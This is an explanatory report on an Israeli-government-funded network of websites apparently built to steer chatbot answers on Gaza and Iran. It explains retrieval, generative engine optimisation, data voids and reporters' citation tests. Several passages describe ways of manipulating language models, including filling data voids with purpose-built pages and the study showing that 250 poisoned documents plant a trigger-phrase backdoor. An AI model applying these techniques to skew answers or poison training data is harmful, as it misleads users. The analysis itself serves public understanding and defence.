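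The choice of grader also matters, because researchers often use a language model to do the scoring. In *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media* (2026), three models rated the same BBC coverage of the Israel-Hamas war as left, centre or right. DeepSeek's most common rating was left (49%), Gemini's was centre (84%), and that of BERT, an older model, was right (46%). The results of a study of chatbots' slant on Israel could also depend on the grader, although left and right are not the same as anti-Israel and pro-Israel.

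## How does a web page get into a chatbot's answer?

A web page can reach a chatbot's answer through the model's training data or through retrieval. Retrieval can pick up a new article within days, while the training route usually takes months.

### Through training

AI companies collect text with crawlers, and many also use public collections. The best known is Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that goes back 18 years, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2026). Companies rarely disclose exactly which pages they use.

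Much of the raw text is useless, so software filters out spam, menus, error messages and badly written pages. These filters are better at catching unreadable text than false or one-sided text, so well-written advocacy can easily pass. Other software removes duplicates and near-duplicates. If the same article appears on ten websites, the model may be trained on only one copy, although reworded versions are more likely to be kept.

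During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the training process slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the real text. A single article barely changes these numbers. The model mostly retains patterns that recur across many documents, plus some passages word for word, and doesn't store a list of pages to look up later. Its developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its replies, which can change how it handles contested subjects.

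DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) says a company can block an offending website from retrieval, but can't easily undo what a model has already learned from a text.

### Through retrieval

Retrieval is easier to study because some chatbots' developer interfaces show what the model searched for and which pages came back. Chen and Koudas (2026) used this information in *What Drives AI Citations?* to follow the process step by step. They sent 651 questions about American home internet providers to the small models that OpenAI and Google offer developers, and repeated the exercise 13 times up to early October 2026. Retrieval probably works similarly for questions about Gaza, although the subject is very different.

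A chatbot doesn't always search the web before it answers. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, reports an audit of Swiss queries in which ChatGPT did not search in 57.8% of runs. When a chatbot doesn't search, its answer comes from what the model learned in training, so a new website can't affect it.

If it does search, the model rewrites the question as search queries. In Chen and Koudas's test, ChatGPT wrote about four per question and kept only 43% of the user's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. These were usually brands it would also have recommended without searching. Chen and Koudas did not test whether ChatGPT does something similar with politics. If it does, it may search for newspapers and organisations it would have named anyway, which would make it harder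 for a new website to be found.

The search system then finds pages, ranks them and passes text from them to the model. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 44% of the pages at the top of its list, 12% of those ranked sixth to tenth and under 4% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. All 22,315 links in its answers led to pages that its searches had returned, so a page must appear in those searches to be cited.

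A high Google ranking is a poor guide to which pages a chatbot will find. For the same queries, 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were missing from Google's top 50. Results also vary between attempts. When Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT the same question twice on the same day, the two sets of cited pages overlapped by only 15%. Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude searches through third-party infrastructure and that its results can vary for that reason too. A reporter who asks a question once therefore learns fairly little about how often a chatbot links to a particular site.

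Finally, the model writes its answer from the user's question, the retrieved text and whatever it learned in training. The links in the answer don't reliably show which of these a statement came from. In Chen and Koudas's data, no cited page supported 46% of ChatGPT's mentions of brands that the user hadn't named. Martinez describes a dated 2023 audit of four search chatbots, in which about a quarter of the citations didn't support the sentence they were attached to.

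Martinez writes the chance of a citation as a product:

P(cited) = P(search) × P(found, given a search) × P(cited, given found)

Suppose a chatbot searches the web for 42% of questions, as in the Swiss audit, and cites 12% of the pages it finds, as in the broadband study. If a website turns up in one in ten searches on its subject, an invented figure, the chatbot would cite it in about one in 200 answers on that subject (0.42 × 0.10 × 0.12 ≈ 0.005). The inputs come from different settings, so this only roughly indicates how quickly the chances of being cited shrink.

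### Why unusual questions are different

Companies keep their ranking methods secret, and these use many signals. An invented example with only two is enough to show why a new website can lose on one question and win on another. Suppose a search system scores pages like this:

score = 0.7 × match + 0.3 × reputation

Match is how closely a page fits the query, and reputation is the system's rating of how trustworthy the website is. Both run from 0 to 1. A page from an established news site competes with a page written specifically to answer the question.

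| Invented case | Match | Reputation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common question, established page | 0.82 | 0.9 | 0.84 |
| Common question, purpose-built page | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.70 |
| Rare question, established page | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.48 |
| Rare question, purpose-built page | 0.91 | 0.2 | 0.70 |

The common question might be how the war in Gaza began, which thousands of articles cover. Here the established page scores much higher than the purpose-built page. Better writing would not change that, because even a perfect match of 1.0 would raise the purpose-built page's score only to 0.76.

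The rare question might be which American states gain jobs from a particular joint missile project with Israel. The established site's best page covers the war in general and mentions the project once. Its match drops to 0.30, so it falls behind the purpose-built page, even though that page is no better than before. With these weights, the established page needs a match of about 0.61 to stay ahead.

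Researchers call the second situation a data void, meaning a question on which so few reliable pages exist that anyone who writes about it is easily found. The term comes from research on search engines. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* whether data voids also explain why chatbots sometimes cite the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. On 22 April 2025, from Britain and Switzerland, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok 13 questions based on Russian disinformation and collected 416 answers.

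Only 5% of the answers supported the false claim, and 8%, or 34 answers, referred to a Pravda site. Three of the 13 questions were about broad claims that well-known media had already debunked. All 34 answers that referred to a Pravda site were responses to the other ten questions, which were much more specific. Twenty of the 34 were responses to questions that the researchers had written to match details found only in Pravda stories, for example about biological laboratories in Armenia. Copilot produced nearly all of the 34 answers.

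Alyukov and colleagues conclude that most of these references result from gaps in reliable information rather than from manipulation. But a reference can result from both, because a propagandist can look for a gap and fill it.

Alyukov and colleagues note that people can create data voids artificially. Lawfare, an American publication on national security, puts more weight than they do on deliberate attempts to exploit these voids. The Alyukov study used 13 questions and chatbots from early 2025, so it is too small and too old to settle how often this happens now.

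Gaza is among the most heavily reported subjects in the world, so a new website has little chance of getting into a chatbot's answers to the main questions about it. A new site probably has a better chance with narrower questions about the American alliance with Israel.

### What makes a citation more likely

Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues began research on generative engine optimisation, and named the field, in *GEO* (2023). They compiled 10,000 questions with the top five Google results for each. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question from its five pages and measured how much of the answer drew on each page, giving more weight to earlier sentences. They then altered one page and measured again.

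An unaltered page averaged a 19.3% share. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2% and citing sources to 24.6%. Stuffing the page with keywords, an old search-engine trick, lowered it to 17.7%. The improvement from quotations is about 41% in relative terms and is the main source of the paper's claim that optimisation can raise visibility by "up to 40%".

Martinez writes that marketers often present that number as a promise of ranking highly in ChatGPT. But the model was given all five pages, so the experiment could not show whether optimisation helps a chatbot find a page. The shares also add up to 100%, so a page can gain share only if another loses it.

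*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto et al., 2025) later tested various rewriting methods across six subject areas, with less encouraging results. By Martinez's count, only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject brought a significant improvement, and none of the three involved answering questions. The order in which the model received the documents mattered more. For news questions, a document gained an average of 0.70 places in the answer if the model received it first and lost an average of 0.70 if it received it eighth.

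*SAGEO Arena* (Kim and colleagues, 2026) restores the search stage, using a collection of about 171,000 documents. Martinez reports that rewriting the body of a page made it about 9% less likely to reach the top 20 search results and 6% less likely to be cited. Rewriting a page to suit the model can evidently make it harder to find.

Chen and Koudas compared real citations over 90 days for pages from the same website, so that a famous site's popularity would not distort the results. Pages whose titles and paragraphs closely matched people's questions were cited more often. A match one standard deviation closer went with 14% more citations for titles and 15.5% more for the best-matching paragraph. Piro's Hanover Institute seems to have had something like this in mind when choosing its headlines. CTech's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026) quotes examples such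 as "Is there a starvation policy in Gaza?"

Several popular recommendations, such as adding a block of frequently asked questions, failed the same test. Chen and Koudas found that pages with these blocks had 18% more citations when compared across websites, but no significant advantage over other pages on the same site. The difference arose because popular websites use such blocks more often. Within a website, all the page features together explained only 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citations, while how often and how high ChatGPT's search ranked a page explained 32%. This fits Stouffer's stated goal of making information easier to retrieve.

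In the newest test, *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented 80 brands and published six versions of each brand's product page on the live web, five of them optimized by different methods. The best method, which repeatedly revises text in response to a model's rankings, produced the top-ranked page for 66% to 76% of brands on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. Claude, which received the text directly through its developer connection, ranked that method's pages last on average. Any two of the three chatbots that favored the method chose the same winner for only 49% to 66% of brands.

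Kong and colleagues gave the chatbots the web addresses, so their results also provide little evidence about whether a chatbot would have found the pages by itself. They did find a problem with adding statistics, one of the techniques from 2023. A checking program flagged all 80 descriptions with added statistics because they contained numbers that the product specifications did not support.

Martinez found no technique whose effect on whether chatbots find a page is lasting and consistent from one chatbot to another. Most of this research is also about products and general knowledge, and a chatbot citing a page does not mean that anyone's opinion has changed.

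### Could a few hundred articles change the model itself?

Drop Site's *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* describes the campaign's pages as a "drop in the bucket" of Common Crawl, but cites research suggesting that about 250 malicious documents are enough to manipulate a chatbot, whatever the size of the model.

The finding comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into the training data, each containing a snippet of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish.

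The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 for every model size, making the models produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained the trigger. Those 250 documents were just 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

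This is a serious security problem but a poor guide to what Parscale's websites could do. The attackers supplied the trigger phrase's only meaning in the training data, so nothing contradicted it. A model learns about Israel from an enormous number of documents that disagree with one another, and 250 more articles would have to compete with all of them.

The attack also counted as a success only if the model behaved normally without the trigger. An influence campaign needs to change the answers to ordinary questions, which contain no trigger. Souly and colleagues did not measure opinions. They also put the documents straight into the training data, whereas a real web page must first be crawled and pass the filters. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

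The study does undermine the argument that the campaign's pages are too small a share of the web to matter, because a tiny share can matter when nothing competes with it. By the same logic, a few articles might teach a model about an obscure organisation that no one else has written about, though Souly and colleagues did not test this.

### State media and political answers

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied political opinions directly in *State media control influences large language models*. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training set derived from Common Crawl, for wording from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the total and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share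 with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword.

Commercial models had apparently learned from such text too. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of 20-word phrases typical of state media when given the first half. Messing, a co-author, has since reported that newer models complete substantially more.

To test whether this kind of text changes answers, the researchers trained Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters, further on scripted Chinese news. After 6,400 articles, its answers to Chinese-language questions about China were more favorable to the government than the original model's answers almost 80% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the training had no effect. Training on other Chinese text also made the answers more favorable, but less strongly. The original model's answers described China as an autocratic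 country, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, they described it as a democracy.

Commercial models showed a similar pattern. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in both languages, human raters judged the Chinese-language answer more favorable to China's government 75% of the time. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they can't know how closely their experiment resembles commercial training, and that no single part of their evidence is decisive.

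Propaganda in training data can shift a model's political answers, even without a secret trigger. But conditions were much better for the Chinese government than they are for Parscale. Llama 2's main training included relatively little Chinese text, and the model was then trained on a concentrated dose of the scripted articles. Waight and colleagues expect such influence to be strongest when an institution produces a large volume of text, repeats its key phrases consistently and writes in a language that few other countries use. Parscale's team can repeat phrases, but it writes in English, where it competes with more text than it would in any other language.

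The Parscale websites also have far fewer posts. Drop Site counts hundreds, compared with 6,400 articles in the experiment and millions of matching documents in CulturaX. A smaller number of articles might have had some effect, since 6,400 was the smallest number for which Waight and colleagues show results. But only 12% of the matching documents in CulturaX came from known government or news sites. Most of the Chinese state's wording had reached the training data through other websites that repeated it, and the Parscale websites have few readers who could repeat their wording.

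## What did Parscale's team build, and how did it test it?

Parscale's team built at least eleven websites, each with its own name and subject. Nine consist mostly of articles that a chatbot could retrieve. The other two look more like campaign advertising and seem meant for people.

### The websites

Four of the sites argue that Americans benefit from Israel or have much in common with it. According to the Washington Examiner, Allyvia makes the case for the US-Israel alliance, Econora covers economic cooperation, Innovascope Israeli technology, and Culturavia cultural links. They also take up narrower political causes. In January, Allyvia reported on bills that would make US government documents call the West Bank "Judea and Samaria", the biblical name that Israel's government uses (Clock Tower X, 2026). On Culturavia, *A Different Christian Voice on Israel Is Beginning to Be Heard* (Clock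 Tower X, 2026) complained of a "familiar pattern" in which church statements focus on Israeli policies and Palestinian suffering.

Another five sites deal with war and with Israel's enemies. Fact Signal calls itself a fact-checking site. Compassion Pulse covers the human cost of war, and its articles include Clock Tower X's *Aid Convoys and Civilian Protection* (2025), on convoys that Israel coordinated. Cognitura calls itself a research and education platform on how radical groups recruit. Justorium covers law. On its Facebook page, which had three followers in July 2026, Clock Tower X (2026) describes Israel's response to Hamas as consistent with international law.

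Paxpoint, the fifth, is supposed to highlight Israel's commitment to peace and coexistence, but much of what it publishes is about why peace is not yet possible. In January 2026, Clock Tower X wrote there that the second phase of any peace plan must treat the disarmament of Hamas as "non-negotiable". In March, Clock Tower X's *Promised Reform, Old Practice* (2026) accused the Palestinian Authority, which governs parts of the West Bank, of still paying prisoners and "martyrs" after promising to stop. In June, Clock Tower X welcomed a ceasefire with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, but added that "the goal cannot simply be another ceasefire". These are common positions in Israeli politics, and a government may reasonably argue for them. But they put the burden of making peace on the other side, which a reader might not expect given Paxpoint's name and slogan.

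Pages like Feeding You Fiction and The Truth About Iran can collect contacts and spread videos, but they contain little text for a chatbot to use. In November 2025, Clock Tower X's *Feeding You Fiction* (2025) consisted of a short video, a few slogans about the press and Hamas, and a sign-up form that required an email address and a phone number. An email of 22 April 2026 from The Truth About Iran promoted a new video ad with the line "If you mess with America, there are consequences" and asked recipients to share the ad with friends, according to a copy filed by Clock Tower X (2026).

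This difference probably explains why press counts of the sites differ. Axios counted nine, and the Examiner at least eleven. In May 2026, the bottom of a Fact Signal page linked to eight sister sites, making nine with Fact Signal itself. Axios was describing the sites that the team had designed for AI platforms, so it most likely meant these nine. The Examiner also counted Feeding You Fiction and The Truth About Iran, which the Fact Signal page left out. Drop Site counted ten, according to Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026), a Portuguese version of Drop Site's report.

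The links on Fact Signal appeared under the heading "Friends for Peace", the name "John" had used in his texts to the mother in Alabama. So the team made little effort to hide that the sites were connected.

### What the pages are like

In the copies that Clock Tower X files with the Justice Department, the team's articles follow a template. Most open with a short introduction and a list of "key takeaways", continue under descriptive headings and end with a conclusion and numbered footnotes. Longer ones have a table of contents. Many link to other articles on the same site. One that Clock Tower X filed in August 2026 links to Paxpoint's pages on Syria's security forces and on the Abraham Accords, Israel's 2020 agreements with several Arab states.

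The sourcing is weaker than the footnotes make it look. Fact Signal's *Engineering a Narrative*, from May 2026, argues that aid groups and the media declared a famine in Gaza before they had the data, and that they blurred projections and facts. It tells readers to "look at the evidence", but it contains no figures or dates and doesn't name any aid group, journalist or news outlet that made a false claim.

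Fact Signal's article has four footnotes. They lead to the Israeli government's reply to a hunger assessment, an Israeli research institute, an American opinion piece that calls the famine a myth, and an article by HonestReporting, a pro-Israel media monitoring group. The HonestReporting article has almost the same title and argument as Fact Signal's. HonestReporting had earlier asked whether Gaza photographers knew in advance about Hamas's attack of 7 October. *From slander to exile*, an investigation by the journalists' network Forbidden Stories, found no basis for the speculation. HonestReporting said that it had only asked questions.

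Fact Signal is partly right about projections. In March 2024 the IPC, the system that UN agencies and aid groups use to classify hunger, projected a famine in northern Gaza, and that June its reviewers found that the evidence did not show one. But in August 2025 the IPC concluded that famine was under way in and around Gaza City, a finding Israel disputed. By December, after a ceasefire had let in more food, the IPC no longer classified any part of Gaza as in famine. *Engineering a Narrative* leaves out this sequence, so a chatbot that relied on it would miss the most important fact about the subject.

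Other articles use a wider range of sources. A Cognitura piece on opposition to American data centers cites Fox News, the Brookings Institution and a university study, and acknowledges that claims of Chinese influence over activists are controversial. But some of its evidence is weak. Its examples of the supposed alliance between climate activists and enemies of the West include Greta Thunberg wearing a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with the Palestinian cause, at pro-Palestinian events.

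The same article, which Israel paid for, warns that "foreign backed" campaigns may be paying for opposition to data centers. The Examiner found that many of the sites carried complaints about foreign influence, and called this somewhat ironic. Parscale disagreed, saying he was correcting foreign disinformation.

Clock Tower X's *Historical Context of Gaza Before 2005*, a Fact Signal article from July 2026, is more neutral, at least in form. It opens with the question of whether Israel wants permanent control of Gaza or sees its presence as a temporary security measure. Its stated aim is to weigh official statements against documented actions and present "competing interpretations". The article suits a chatbot better than *Engineering a Narrative* does, because it starts with a question someone might ask.

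The filed articles carry a line, required by US law, disclosing that Clock Tower X distributes them "on behalf of the State of Israel". On the live pages, the line is usually at the bottom, below the copyright notice, while the top might say "Global Intelligence Hub" or "Research & Education Platform". A person can scroll down and find the disclosure, but a chatbot may receive only the passage that best matches a question, without the last line of the page.

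The team seems to have built the sites quickly. In late January 2026, a Paxpoint page still had the placeholder contact details that come with website templates, according to a copy filed by Clock Tower X. The email address was at "mysite.com" and the phone number was 123-456-7890.

Press descriptions can also make the network's output sound larger than it is. The Examiner reported that the network published "hundreds of pages' worth of articles" in the first weeks of the Iran war. In the filed copies, articles from Fact Signal and Innovascope each take up six printed pages, much of it menus and empty space. At that length, 300 pages would be about 50 articles. Even the hundreds of posts that Drop Site counted are very few compared with what news organisations publish on the same subjects.

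### The article on Gaza's journalists

Critics have singled out two articles. One, *The Reality Behind Gaza's "Journalists"*, asserts that most journalists in Gaza were linked to terrorist organisations, Drop Site reported.

The nearest thing to evidence for this is *About 60% of the Gazans classified as journalists*, a study by the Meir Amit Intelligence and Terrorism Information Center, an Israeli research center with close ties to the country's intelligence community. Benson and Novoselsky (2025) write in *Dual Roles Undermine Trust in Media* that the study examined 266 media workers reported killed between October 2023 and November 2025 and classed 157 of them, or 59%, as members or affiliates of terrorist organisations. It is unclear whether the Parscale article relied on this study.

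Even if the 59% figure is right, it applies only to the journalists killed, not to all journalists in Gaza. Israel says it targets members of armed groups, so one would expect them to be overrepresented among the dead. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 journalists, if 200 had links to Hamas and were six times as likely to be killed as the rest, 60% of those killed would have had links, compared with 20% of the whole group.

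A link to Hamas can mean different things. Hamas governed Gaza for years and runs media outlets there, so some affiliated journalists may have been fighters and others only reporters. Under the laws of war, journalists are civilians and lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, so working for a Hamas broadcaster does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

Press organisations give a very different account. Israel has killed 210 Palestinian journalists inside Gaza, according to Committee to Protect Journalists figures published by GIJN, a network of investigative reporters. Forbidden Stories' *Where International Law Goes to Die* found that such deaths go unpunished even when Israeli forces appear to have targeted a journalist. Another common accusation is that Gaza's journalists stage their footage, which Reporters Without Borders' *Gazawood* describes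 as a smear campaign.

The press organisations' lists have had errors too. The pro-Israel newspaper The Algemeiner reports in *Journalist Groups Continue to Sneak Terrorists Off Gaza Lists* that the International Federation of Journalists removed eight people with alleged links to terrorism, and later a radio manager. The newspaper says more names should be removed. Some people on the lists were therefore probably not journalists in the ordinary sense, but these corrections are far from enough to show that most of Gaza's journalists had links to terrorism.

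### The article on Hind Rajab

The other article casts doubt on the killing of Hind Rajab, a Palestinian girl who died in Gaza City on 29 January 2024. Drop Site gives her age as five, others as six. She was trapped in a car with relatives and pleaded by phone for emergency workers to rescue her. Her body was found on 10 February, with those of six relatives. Two paramedics who had gone to help her also died.

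Israel first claimed that none of its forces had been there. It later said that the 335 bullet holes in the car came from an exchange of fire between its troops and armed Palestinians, according to *New Al Jazeera documentary reveals evidence in Hind Rajab family’s killing* (2025).

The most detailed independent investigation is *The Killing of Hind Rajab* (2024) by Forensic Architecture, a research group at Goldsmiths in London, which worked with Earshot, a group that specialises in analysing sound. They used satellite images and audio from that day, and found several Israeli tanks near the car and no evidence of an exchange of fire. TVC News reported that they estimated a tank was 13 to 23 metres away when it fired on the family. They also reconstructed the likely path of the tank shell that hit the ambulance.

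The tanks' presence contradicts Israel's first account, regardless of who paid for the investigation. Al Jazeera commissioned it, and Parscale's supporters would point out that Qatar funds the network. Israel's second account would need evidence of Palestinian gunfire, and the Israeli military refused to answer Al Jazeera's questions about the incident. Some details, such as the exact distance, are estimates, but there is much less doubt that Israeli forces were there, and the available evidence strongly suggests that they killed her.

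### How the team tested the sites

The only detailed account of the testing comes from Axios, which spoke to the people involved. Market Brew worked out what kind of content AI platforms would be most likely to pick up. The team designed the nine websites to match, then built an imitation AI platform and checked whether it drew on them. The team concluded that text does best with solid sources, a factual tone and a tight structure.

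Search modelling usually works in four steps. The modellers collect questions and the pages that a real search system returns for them. They measure features of those pages, such as how closely the text matches the question and how many other sites link to it. They then adjust the weight of each feature in a formula until it ranks the pages in roughly the same order as the real system. Finally, they run a draft page through the formula, edit the page and see whether it moves up.

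It is not publicly known whether the imitation platform worked this way, how many questions the team asked, which pages besides the team's own it could choose from, or how often it picked the same pages as ChatGPT or Claude. If it could choose only between the Parscale websites and a handful of others, it would have drawn on the Parscale websites often, regardless of their quality.

An imitation chatbot is useful for comparing two versions of a page. The team can hold everything else constant, repeat the test hundreds of times at little cost, and learn whether a clearer heading makes a passage match a likely question more closely. The team can also find technical faults, such as text that software cannot read. Real chatbots are harder to use for this because their answers change from one attempt to the next.

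It is a much poorer guide to whether a page will beat the rest of the web, because outsiders don't know the real formulas and can easily miss something important. In the invented scores for a common question, the established page beat the purpose-built page by 0.84 to 0.70 because of its website's reputation. An imitation that measured only how well a page matches the question would score the purpose-built page higher, by 0.91 to 0.82, and its builders would wrongly think they had succeeded.

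One imitation also can't represent every chatbot. In Kong and colleagues' experiment with invented brands, the optimisation method that worked best on ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok came last on Claude. Companies change their search systems without notice too, so an imitation that was accurate in autumn 2025 could be wrong by spring 2026.

The team could settle much of this with a fairly simple test. It would use the imitation to predict which pages ChatGPT will cite for new questions, then ask ChatGPT each question many times and compare the results. Each question must be repeated because ChatGPT's citations vary so much that even a perfect imitation could predict only how often a page appears, not whether it will appear in a particular answer. Parscale's team has not published results from such a test.

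Market Brew sells this kind of modelling, and Parscale's firm has invested in it, so both have reason to describe the test as a success. The advice the test produced is plausible but not new. Researchers had recommended citing sources since 2023, and later experiments found that most such rewriting brings little benefit.

The advice about solid sources also has a weakness. Software can easily count footnotes or recognise a factual tone, but it is much worse at checking whether the footnotes support the claims or all come from one side. *Engineering a Narrative* has headings, takeaways and footnotes, so it would probably do reasonably well on structure whether or not it is accurate.

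### Stouffer's defence

Stouffer, who says nobody can persuade an AI system directly, described the work to Axios as "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of" the conversation. Publishers do this by structuring and sourcing their information well.

He is right about the mechanism, and many companies, charities and universities now try to make their pages easier for chatbots to find. If an accurate page on Israel's aid convoys goes unread because its text is badly organised, fixing it would improve chatbots' answers.

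But being eligible can matter a great deal in a data void. If the only close match for a question is on Allyvia, the chatbot may take most of its answer from Israel's page. The person asking then gets Israel's argument, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. Axios also reported that the project aimed to get AI systems to portray Israel more favorably, which goes further than making facts available.

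Stouffer also assumes, by using the word "facts", that the pages are mostly factual. Some are, such as the Allyvia report on the bills in Congress, but the claim about Gaza's journalists is at best a large exaggeration.

### The turn to Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. Sludge reported that within days the network was publishing a coordinated stream of articles about the war. One described the bombing of Iran's Interior Ministry as an advance for human rights. Another presented the killing of Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, as the inevitable end of a conflict that Iran had started in 1979. Others linked American anti-war protesters to funding networks connected to the Chinese Communist Party.

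The network also gained a new site, The Truth About Iran, and the existing sites adapted the subject to their own themes. On 26 March, Clock Tower X filed a Fact Signal article that mentioned Iranian drone attacks only days earlier on bases in the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait. In May, an Innovascope article explained how Israeli AI had helped American forces find missile launch sites and air defences. Four of its seven footnotes cite The Jerusalem Post or the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv. The sites also continued to cover older subjects, such as the Palestinian Authority's payments, which Paxpoint wrote about in the first week of the war.

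Publishing quickly makes sense for a campaign aimed at retrieval, because early in a war many specific questions have few published answers. The team already had the websites, the template and the writers, so it could add a new subject without starting over.

Parscale told the Examiner that his team was addressing "demonstrably false claims by Iran" that careless outlets had repeated. He also said that what it published matched longstanding US policy, including the Trump administration's support for Israel. Some of the articles may correct false Iranian claims, but many of the themes the Examiner found go well beyond that, including the argument that the war was necessary and the suggestion that American intervention could bring democracy to Iran. A fact-checker couldn't confirm either of these, because the first is a political judgment and the second is a prediction.

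The claim that Iranians had "celebrated" the strikes may well be true of some Iranians, but nobody could have reliably measured opinion across a country of about 90 million people in the first days of a bombing campaign.

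## Have the chatbots' answers changed?

Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini have all drawn on the Parscale websites in published tests. But nobody has measured how often chatbots do this in ordinary use, or shown that the sites changed what a chatbot told people about Israel.

Coverage of the campaign tends to conflate four things. A page can be in a model's training data, a chatbot can retrieve it, the chatbot can cite it, and the page can make the chatbot's answer different from what it would have been without it.

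These do not always happen together. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT retrieves far more pages than it cites. A page can therefore influence an answer without being linked. A chatbot can also link to a page that only repeats what the chatbot would have written anyway. Israel is paying for changed answers, which are the hardest of the four to demonstrate.

### What reporters found

Three news organisations published tests of the sites between March and July 2026.

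| Published | Chatbots | Question | Tries | Result | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, Washington Examiner | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude | Not published | Not published | No citations | Citation |
| April, Axios | ChatGPT | About Israel and Hamas, in language from one of the sites | One | No citations | Citation |
| July, Drop Site | Perplexity, Copilot | Whether closer military cooperation with Israel benefits the US (Perplexity) | Unclear | Perplexity answered "Yes", with Allyvia as top source; Copilot also cited the sites | Retrieval and citation |
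| July, Drop Site | Gemini, Copilot, Perplexity | Benefits of technological cooperation with Israel | Unclear | All three used the sites as sources | Retrieval and citation |
| July, Drop Site | Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity, Copilot | Latest news from paxpoint.org | Unclear | The first three mentioned Israel's role; the last two did not | Whether chatbots identify the source |
| July, Drop Site | The same five | Questions that seemed not to need a web search | Unclear | Signs of knowledge in Gemini, Copilot and sometimes Perplexity | Possibly training data |

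The Examiner's article doesn't give its prompts or the number of attempts, so nobody can repeat its test. Axios's search was a harder test for the campaign than it may look. Using a site's own wording should help ChatGPT find that site, but a great many other sources also cover questions about Israel and Hamas.

Drop Site chose questions about American interests. Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026) reported that when Drop Site asked Perplexity whether enhancing military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered only "Yes". Allyvia exists to make that argument. According to YAC News, its articles include "The Economic and Security Benefits of U.S. Support for Israel", a title that closely matches Drop Site's question.

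The result on technological cooperation comes from NoonPost's *How does Israeli propaganda creep into AI answers about Gaza?* (2026), which summarises Drop Site's findings. NoonPost is an Arab outlet openly hostile to Israel, but it interprets the tests fairly cautiously.

The accounts of these citations do not include ChatGPT or Claude. But NoonPost reports that ChatGPT repeatedly cited Piro's Hanover Institute when Politico tested it in August, so it can use sites of this kind as sources.

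The choice of chatbot probably mattered. Perplexity says its product searches the internet in real time, whereas ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Copilot also produced nearly all the references to Pravda sites in Alyukov and colleagues' 2025 test. The Examiner got no citations from Gemini in March, while Gemini used the sites in July. The reporters probably asked different questions, so the difference may have nothing to do with the passing of time.

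Perplexity's "Yes" is the closest thing to evidence of a changed answer, but it is weak evidence. Close military cooperation with Israel has been American policy for decades, and there are many pages in favor of it that Israel did not pay for, so Perplexity might have answered "Yes" without finding Allyvia. Drop Site would have had to repeat the question with Allyvia excluded to find out. One word is a poor answer to a disputed political question either way, but that may be more Perplexity's fault than Parscale's.

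### Did the chatbots identify Israel as the source?

When Drop Site asked chatbots for the latest news from paxpoint.org, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini described the site as part of an Israeli influence operation, while Perplexity and Copilot did not, according to Correio do Brasil.

The question named Paxpoint, so the test can't show whether a chatbot would have found the site by itself. Naming the site also made the task easier, because a chatbot that searches for the name may find press reports linking Paxpoint to Israel. Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini could do worse on an ordinary question about Gaza, for which they may never receive the disclosure line. Perplexity did badly on both kinds of question. YAC News reports that its answer on military cooperation gave no sign that a foreign government had paid for Allyvia.

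Beejoli Shah, a Perplexity spokesperson, told Drop Site that the company built the product to give people citations and links from several sources, so that they can read the original text and reach their own conclusions. A user who scrolled to the bottom of Allyvia would find the disclosure. But most of the sites average only a few hundred unique visitors a month, according to Drop Site, so few people seem to follow the links.

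### Are the sites in the training data?

Drop Site also looked for the sites in Common Crawl. It had Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, query the archive, then checked a sample of the results by hand. It found 912 captures between January and June 2026, NoonPost reports, including 220 of Paxpoint, 158 of Allyvia, 108 of Fact Signal and 106 of Cognitura. A capture is one saved copy of a page, so a page saved in three different months counts three times. The number of separate articles may therefore be well below 912.

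Even the 912 captures Drop Site counted are a tiny share of the archive. They average 152 a month, and the October 2026 crawl alone has 2.16 billion pages, according to Common Crawl. If the earlier crawls were of similar size, that is about one page in 14 million. DFRLab had searched the same archive for Russia's Pravda network, but that network has published millions of pieces of propaganda.

Drop Site points out that Common Crawl supplied 80% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3. But that model dates from 2020, and companies now disclose much less about what they train on. The captures show that a company could easily have trained a model on the Parscale websites, but not that any company did or that the pages passed its filters.

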